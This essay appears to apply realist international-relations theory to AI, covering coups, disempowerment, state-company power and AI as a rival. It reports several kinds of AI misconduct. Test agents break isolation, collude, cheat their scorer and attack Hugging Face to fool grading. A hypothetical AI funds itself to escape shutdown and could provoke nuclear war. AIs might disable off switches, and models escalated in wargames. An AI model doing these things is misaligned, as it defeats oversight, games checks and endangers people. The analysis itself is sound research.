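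The plotter would also have to trust the AI. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observes that someone who used AI to seize power couldn't easily use humans to control it at the same time, so the AI might take power for itself. This should deter a sensible plotter, but people who attempt coups already risk prison or death and are often overconfident. A better protection for now is that armies still consist of people. A plotter would have to wait until AI controlled a large part of a country's weapons, which gives legislatures time to decide whose orders that AI should obey.

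### The intelligence curse

A government could also stop caring about its people without breaking any law. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI would remove its reasons to care. According to the paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, companies would first stop hiring for entry-level jobs and then lay people off at higher and higher levels. Chips, robots and electricity would come to matter more than workers. Companies and governments that get their income from AI would then have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals, and people without jobs couldn't threaten to strike. Whoever was powerful at that point might stay powerful permanently.

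The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with a lot of oil or minerals to have worse governments than similar countries without them. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* explains how this can happen. A dictator can hire foreign contractors to extract the oil and use the proceeds to pay security forces, so he needs little from most of the population.

In 2024, individual income and payroll taxes provided about 84% of American federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11%. If AI replaced most paid work, the government would have to get far more of its money from a few companies. It might then have to bargain with those companies much as earlier rulers bargained with their subjects.

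Norway, the best counterexample, was already a stable democracy when it found its first big oilfield in 1969, and its government has saved much of the revenue in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals does not generally lead to dictatorship. Their data went back to the nineteenth century for some countries. If Haber and Menaldo are right, a country with good institutions might share the income from AI widely.

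But Norway's government still depended on its citizens after the country found oil, because most of them went on working in other industries, paying taxes and serving in the army. AI that replaced them in all these roles would strain Norway's institutions more than oil has. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies with members chosen by lot. These might make good decisions, but they would still need a way to make a ruler with robot soldiers obey them.

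### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without a coup, a hostile AI or any sudden advance in technology. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans to take part in them. AI could replace those humans one job at a time. Each replacement might make sense for the company or ministry that made it, since competitors that used AI would be faster and cheaper. As people lost influence in one area, they would also find it harder to keep it in others. For example, people with less money would find it harder to influence elections, and might then fail to get laws that protected their income.

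Part of this argument is familiar from realism, which holds that states under anarchy copy whatever makes their rivals stronger. A government that kept human officials and generals for the sake of democracy might fall behind one that replaced them with AI. Citizens who wanted to keep people in charge would have to persuade their own government to accept that risk, or persuade rival governments to keep people in charge too.

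*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because people who were losing their jobs could vote for restrictions, file lawsuits or sabotage data centres, and companies might struggle to sell to people with no income. A slow decline gives people more chances to respond than a coup does. However, they could respond most effectively while the economy still needed them, which might be before most of them saw the danger.

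### What companies and governments control

The companies that build AI could also take power from governments. Segal calls the private sector's influence a defining characteristic of the AI age. Segal reports that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in AI research outside defence in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Companies understand their models better than regulators do, so a government might be unprepared for a breakthrough.

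| | Who mainly controls it | What limits that control |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Companies | Governments can restrict sales or use |
| Computing | Companies | Data centres sit on some government's territory |
| Talent | Companies | Governments issue visas, and researchers can resign |
| Revenue | Companies | Governments can tax it or stop the sales that produce it |
| Law | Governments | Companies lobby, go to court and set technical standards |
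| Territory and force | Governments | Armed forces increasingly use the companies' software |
| Electricity | Utilities that governments regulate | Companies can build their own power plants |
| Export licences | Governments | Companies can threaten to lose business to foreigners |

Companies control more of what makes AI better than governments do, but they depend on things that governments control. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, an average of about $52 billion a year. Only about a dozen countries spend more than that on their armed forces. But Anthropic reportedly can't cancel about 80% of these commitments, so a government that stopped its sales for long enough could ruin it. States also grant shareholders the privilege of not being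 liable for a company's debts.

A government's power over a company also depends on whether it can buy the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and in early 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Segal notes that American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran at the time. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* lists seven other companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic had been years ahead of them, the Pentagon would have had much less leverage. A company's lead over its domestic competitors therefore affects its power over its own government, much as a country's lead affects its power over other states.

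### The suspension of Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 tested whether the US government could still command a leading AI company. Anthropic had released its best model in two versions, Mythos 5 for selected users and Fable 5, which had more safeguards, for everyone else. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law to block both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company shut them down for everyone late that evening.

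RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that the White House worried about Chinese access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak was narrow and exposed minor vulnerabilities that other public models could find too. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also said the government's letter gave no details. It complied anyway, while calling for a process set out in law that would let the government block unsafe models.

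The government then let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. He adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which open hostility with the administration could have made harder.

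In Waltz's terms this was hierarchy, because the government gave a command and the company obeyed within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind, so the government did not need a new law. But the government had relied on one company to report the problem and on another to fix it. It had also shown only that it could stop a company from doing something, and the Pentagon had found it much harder to make Anthropic do something the company objected to. Anthropic also had no AI that could have protected it from the police if it had refused the order.

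### The White House accord and early access

The government asked for much less on 29 September, when President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of each company's board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing.

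Trump called the AI accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire auditors by the end of December and to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

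The administration seems to have accepted a weak agreement, based on self-policing, because it didn't want to slow the industry. The companies probably weren't too strong for the government to demand more, given the June order and the fact that Amodei wanted a stronger agreement. The administration has also kept the option of going further. Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's AI task force, said in October that companies are responsible for what their AI does, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. But if the government leaves most of the checking to companies for years, it may lack the expertise to take over when it wants to.

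The government is also getting earlier access to the companies' models, under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the rules were secret and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the rules and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

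Early access makes the government less dependent on what companies choose to tell it, but it could also strengthen the president against Congress and the courts, which can't easily supervise a process whose rules they haven't seen. Davidson and his colleagues worry about exclusive access to powerful AI whether a company or a head of state has it. A policy that protects the state from companies could therefore make a coup from inside the government easier, unless other institutions also had access.

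### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the best-known example of a company that became a ruler. In 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes from about 20 million people. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

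The British government was slow to take control of the East India Company, partly because it shared in the profits. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned shares. The Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772, after a famine that killed millions in Bengal. Parliament rescued it with a loan of £1.4 million and began to supervise it, then took away its trading rights in stages. The Crown took over the government of India in 1858, after much of the Company's Indian army rebelled.

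American politicians could acquire a similar interest in AI companies. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a report that Sam Altman has suggested giving American sovereign funds a 5% stake in leading AI companies. A 5% stake in Anthropic would have been worth about $48 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Such stakes would give the public a share of the gains, but the government would also lose money whenever it restricted the companies' products.

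The comparison fails in other ways. The Company ruled people who lived months from London by ship, so ministers often learned of its actions too late to object. AI companies have their headquarters and most of their staff within reach of the government that regulates them. They also have no armies or subjects, and they compete with each other, whereas the Company had a legal monopoly for most of its history. Today's companies are therefore much weaker than the Company was in 1800.

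A company with superintelligence could be much stronger than the East India Company was. The East India Company needed Indian soldiers, who could rebel, and it never had the means to overthrow the government in London. AI that could hack, persuade and design weapons would work as well against the company's own government as against foreign ones. Britain also took 101 years after the Battle of Plassey to replace Company rule in India, while a government facing an intelligence explosion might have only a few months to act.

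### When a state still counts as one actor

In 2026, realists can still treat the United States as a single actor on questions of war and of who may buy American technology, because its government can overrule any of its AI companies. China fits this assumption at least as well. In November 2020, its regulators halted a $37 billion share sale by the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start.

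The assumption works less well for decisions about which AI to build and how fast, because companies mostly make those decisions themselves. A foreign government that wanted to slow American AI would have to consider the aims of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Washington's. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They think companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets.

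If one company gained such a lead in AI that its government could neither replace it nor shut it down, other states would have to treat it as a separate power, as Indian rulers treated the East India Company. They might do so even if it had no territory, because it could offer them things that no government could.

A successful coup would have the opposite effect. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were all obedient machines would run a state that came closer than any before it to the single, unified actor that realists assume. Realists also assume that states want to survive, but for this state that might mean only the survival of the ruler. Nuclear deterrence has relied mostly on threats to cities. A ruler who no longer needed the people in them might care less about losing them, so rivals would have to threaten his life or the data centres that kept him in power. In 1980 President Carter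 approved a nuclear strategy that put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership, partly because his advisers doubted that Soviet leaders valued their citizens' lives as highly as their own power.

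## What if the AI itself is the rival?

A ruler who replaced his soldiers and officials with machines would be all-powerful only as long as the machines obeyed him. Rendall and colleagues write that if a superintelligence stopped obeying anyone, it "might itself become the hierarch". In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) distinguish the danger of a superintelligence making war for itself from that of a state using one to make war. Realist theories would help explain a superintelligence's own war only if the AI resembled a state in the ways that matter to realists.

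### What would make an AI an actor?

An actor in the realist sense has its own aims, the means to pursue them, and no authority above it that can compel it. Today's AI agents meet the first two conditions to some extent. People set their goals, but the agents choose most of the steps, sometimes including ones nobody wanted. They also have some means to pursue aims, since they can write software and break into networks. They don't meet the third condition, because the company that runs an agent can normally switch it off, and a government can order the company to do so.

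*Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) considers an AI that could escape this control by earning enough money to pay for its own computing. It would be much harder to shut down than an AI that ran only in one company's known data centre. Panda, who studies nuclear weapons, thinks it could push two nuclear powers towards war without tampering with their weapons. For example, it could pose online as a human analyst with an excellent record of assessing one state's missiles, then, during a crisis, publish false evidence that the state had moved its warheads forward. It might do this because both states were about to regulate the computers it depended on.

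An AI like this would resemble a terrorist group or a criminal gang more than a great power. To rival a great power, it would also have to survive a determined effort to destroy it. It would probably need to control weapons and factories, or have many people willing to defend it.

### Two arguments about seeking power

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources, improve itself and avoid being switched off. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems could prove more with more computers, and it couldn't prove any if somebody switched it off. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, resembles Mearsheimer's explanation of why states with very different aims all seek power. Neither argument depends on hatred or greed, so both can apply to an actor whose final aims are harmless.

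In Mearsheimer's theory, states seek power out of fear, so a state alone in the world would have nobody to arm against. An AI could still use more computers even without rivals, so it would still have a reason to expand if humans made a believable promise to leave it in peace.

Neorealists assume that states want to survive, whereas in the argument about AI, an AI values survival only as a means to its goal. It would have no reason to protect itself in particular if another copy could finish the work, or to survive after the goal was complete. Two AIs with the same goal could also merge without either losing anything it valued. States very rarely merge, though East Germany gave up its statehood to join West Germany in 1990.

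An AI could still act out of fear. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complains that writers on AI risk have concentrated on AIs that pursue their assigned goals in unexpected and harmful ways, and have neglected an AI that comes to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately tries to eliminate them. Thucydides similarly attributed Sparta's decision to go to war to its fear of Athens' growing power. An AI with any long-term goal would have some reason to fear people as long as they could switch it off.

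Critics say that instrumental convergence proves too much, because people also have goals that power would serve and most don't try to take over the world. One reply, in the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, is that a sufficiently powerful person who cared nothing for anyone else probably would try. Most people care about others and have little power. Whether an AI would try therefore depends on how much it cared about people and how well it and its copies could work together, and we can't infer either from the fact that it has a goal.

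### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

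The agents' surprisingly petty motive was to get a passing score on their tasks, though many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

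The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. At least one refused and called another agent's actions malicious in its reasoning, which is quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

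No authority supervised the message board, but the agents didn't behave much like states under anarchy. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help the others, whereas purely self-interested agents would have protected their own scores. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The group also developed rules about who could change shared files, though these worked unevenly, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. The sacrifices were often small, since recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or believed they were already disqualified. Still, the episode suggests that many copies of an AI might cooperate more readily than states do.

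Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. He also mentions OpenAI's account that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's control over them was therefore far from complete. But all the main coordinators the investigators identified had stopped by the morning of 12 July, when their runs ended.

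Instrumental convergence would predict some of this, since the agents sought information, access and allies in order to pass a test. But they were not trying to rule anyone, and they were not superintelligent. The evidence about their motives is also imperfect, because the investigators inferred them from the agents' written reasoning and used often unreliable AI to read most of the very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and the investigators did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The LessWrong commenter blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

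### Why humans and AI might fail to make a deal

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) uses Fearon's bargaining theory to ask why humanity might fail to reach a deal with AIs that had conflicting aims and were about as powerful as we are. These AIs would not necessarily need a government to start a war, since they could begin with strikes or a rebellion inside a weak state.

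The two sides might disagree about who would win. Nobody can calculate an AI's odds in a war from its test scores, nobody has fought such a war before, and even an AI's developers can't fully explain how it makes decisions. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because they will be used to obedient machines. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what the two sides were fighting over. If people were certain of winning, they would expect to keep 80% by fighting, so they would concede no more than 20%. An AI that thought it had more than a one-in-four chance of winning would rather fight than accept that.

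Shifts in power would be a worse problem between people and an AI than they usually are between states. AI can improve suddenly, so people would have a reason to attack before it got stronger, and the AI, expecting this, would have a reason to strike first. The two sides would also be bargaining over sources of power. If people let the AI improve itself, it could demand more next time, and people could do the same if the AI accepted an off switch.

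If a war did start, it might be hard to limit. Thomas Schelling observed that enemies restrain themselves at lines both can recognise, such as a river, a coast or the difference between nuclear and other weapons. These lines work better if each side can answer a violation in kind. But AIs might have no civilians whom people could agree to spare in exchange for human civilians. Poison gas would not hurt AIs, so people could not answer a gas attack in kind. The AIs' data centres might also stand in human cities, where attacking them could kill people.

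Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So limiting the war makes sense only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

People could reduce some of these dangers in advance. Better tests and more research into how AIs reach decisions would make misjudgements less likely. Capping AI capabilities and forbidding AI to improve itself would prevent the most dangerous shifts in power, but rival states would have to agree on the limits. Goldstein also suggests building many kinds of AI that think differently, so that it is harder for them to organise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran the same model, so we can learn little from their attack about whether this would work.

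His other proposals would make AIs more like people or states. They could have their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could stop at a border. They could own property and sign contracts, so that they would lose trade by fighting, or become citizens of democracies, which rarely fight each other. He also adapts the physicist Leo Szilard's idea for nuclear war, proposing a published list that would match each human city with a computing centre of equal value. Some of these measures could backfire, since land, money and votes would make an AI better able to become a rival.

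*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* drew a more hopeful response, that AIs would probably compromise because wars usually damage both sides. But a war might do a superintelligence very little harm. Goldstein accepts that his analysis doesn't cover this case, any more than it covers people who step on anthills. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of the prize, both sides would still prefer some deal to fighting, but it would leave people with only 1% to 2% of the prize. That might be a comfortable amount if the AI had made the world a hundred times richer, but people couldn't stop the AI from taking it later.

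### Can anyone deter an AI?

In *We're all going to die?* (September 2026), Gunitsky asks whether deterrence could work against an AI. A misaligned AI has no cities, territory or population for its enemies to threaten, and no voters or successors to worry about. People could threaten to switch it off, but Gunitsky points out that this deters only an agent that expects the punishment and values its own continuity. He isn't sure that an agent would value its continuity if it could be instantly copied to another server.

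The threat of being switched off could deter an AI that has no survival instinct, if it cares about a task that only it could finish. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. It could try to disable the off switch, but if they caught it, they would certainly switch it off. Trying would then improve its chance of finishing only if its chance of being caught were below 10%. The threat could therefore restrain an AI that is easy to catch, but it would fail against one that people could not catch, or one with a copy elsewhere that could complete the task.

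Gunitsky also says that an AI has no industrial base, but it needs chips and electricity, and people can destroy both, though they would hurt themselves by doing so. MIRI lists a credible will to carry out the threat as a condition for deterrence, and a threat to switch off all AI would become less credible as people came to depend on it more.

Defences would be more dependable than threats because they don't rely on the AI fearing punishment, though a superintelligence would probably be very good at getting past them.

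### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models would behave as leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, making 21 games in all. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side announced an intended action before secretly choosing its actual one, so it could bluff. Occasionally an accident made an action more aggressive than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident.

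The table shows how many games each model won against the other two.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5.2 seemed passive when it had plenty of time but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at a deadline. A developer who had tested it only in relaxed conditions would have misjudged its behavior under pressure.

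No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. Payne also found that superior strength did not help a model if its opponent thought the model was unwilling to use it. This fits Schelling's argument that a threat depends on resolve as well as strength.

Each of the win rates by deadline rests on only four to eight games, so another set of games might have produced a different ranking. Human players might also have been more cautious, since Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models in Payne's games had learned from much human writing about nuclear strategy and may have imitated it. Payne gave them countries to lead and crises to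 win, so their choices are weak evidence of what an AI would do with power of its own. The results are more useful as a warning to governments that might ask such models for advice.

### Controlling an army that could overthrow its government

Gunitsky thinks the relationship between governments and their armies is a better comparison than nuclear deterrence. A government needs an army strong enough to defeat its enemies, but an army that strong can usually overthrow the government. Dictators who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones, divide the command and stop units from sharing information, even though this weakens the army. Saddam Hussein, for example, was so afraid of a coup that he kept most of his best troops out of Baghdad, which made the city easier for the Americans to capture in 2003.

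Gunitsky sees restrictions on what AI can do as a version of the same trade-off. A state that tightly restricted its AI would be safer from the AI but weaker against rival states.

He also argues that governments have to maintain control over their armies indefinitely, and he thinks people will have to do the same with AI instead of waiting for researchers to solve the problem once and for all. But even with a 99% chance of keeping control in any given year, people would have only about a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. Many countries have recovered from military coups, but people might not recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

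The comparison with an army also gives some reason for hope. The American army could presumably overthrow its government but has never tried, mostly because of what its officers believe rather than because anyone has weakened it. If developers could give AI equally reliable values, they would not have to weaken it either. But officers grow up among the people they serve and depend on them for food and pay. An AI would not have that upbringing and might not need people to sustain it, and it could become far more capable within a year.

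One reader asked Gunitsky whether the comparison should apply to the owners of AI companies instead of their machines. The question is reasonable, given the danger of AI-enabled coups.

### The assumption that only humans can be sovereign

Governments might be slow to recognise an AI as an actor because they assume that only humans can rule. In *Sovereignty and the UFO*, Wendt and Duvall (2008) argue that modern sovereignty refers to human beings alone, and that this helps states command their subjects' loyalty and resources. States have therefore had a reason not to investigate UFOs systematically. They assume that none are extraterrestrial, although Wendt and Duvall say that nobody knows this. Taking the possibility seriously would mean admitting that something other than a human might have the power to rule.

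Official indifference to UFOs has simpler explanations, such as the lack of good evidence that any are alien. The taboo has also weakened. In 2022 the Pentagon opened an office to study unexplained sightings, with no apparent harm to human sovereignty. But Wendt and Duvall are right that the belief in exclusively human rule is a habit of thought rather than a law of nature. The pharaohs claimed to be gods, and many European kings claimed that God had appointed them.

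AI challenges the assumption more directly than UFOs do, because everyone agrees AI exists. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that the whole international security system rests on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons. So far, governments have kept to this assumption by treating an AI's actions as those of the company that made it. This works as long as the company can control the AI and can be punished. It would stop working if an AI paid its own bills and had no traceable owner.

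Realists should find it easier than lawyers to accept an AI as a rival, because they care more about what an actor can do than about its legal status. No government recognised the Islamic State when it ruled millions of people in Iraq and Syria, but many governments fought it. Governments would likewise have to treat an AI that could defend itself as a power, whether or not anyone thought it could be sovereign.

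The assumption could do the most harm before then. A government attacked by an independent AI would naturally look for the humans behind the attack, and Panda warns that in a crisis it might conclude that the AI was working for its adversary.
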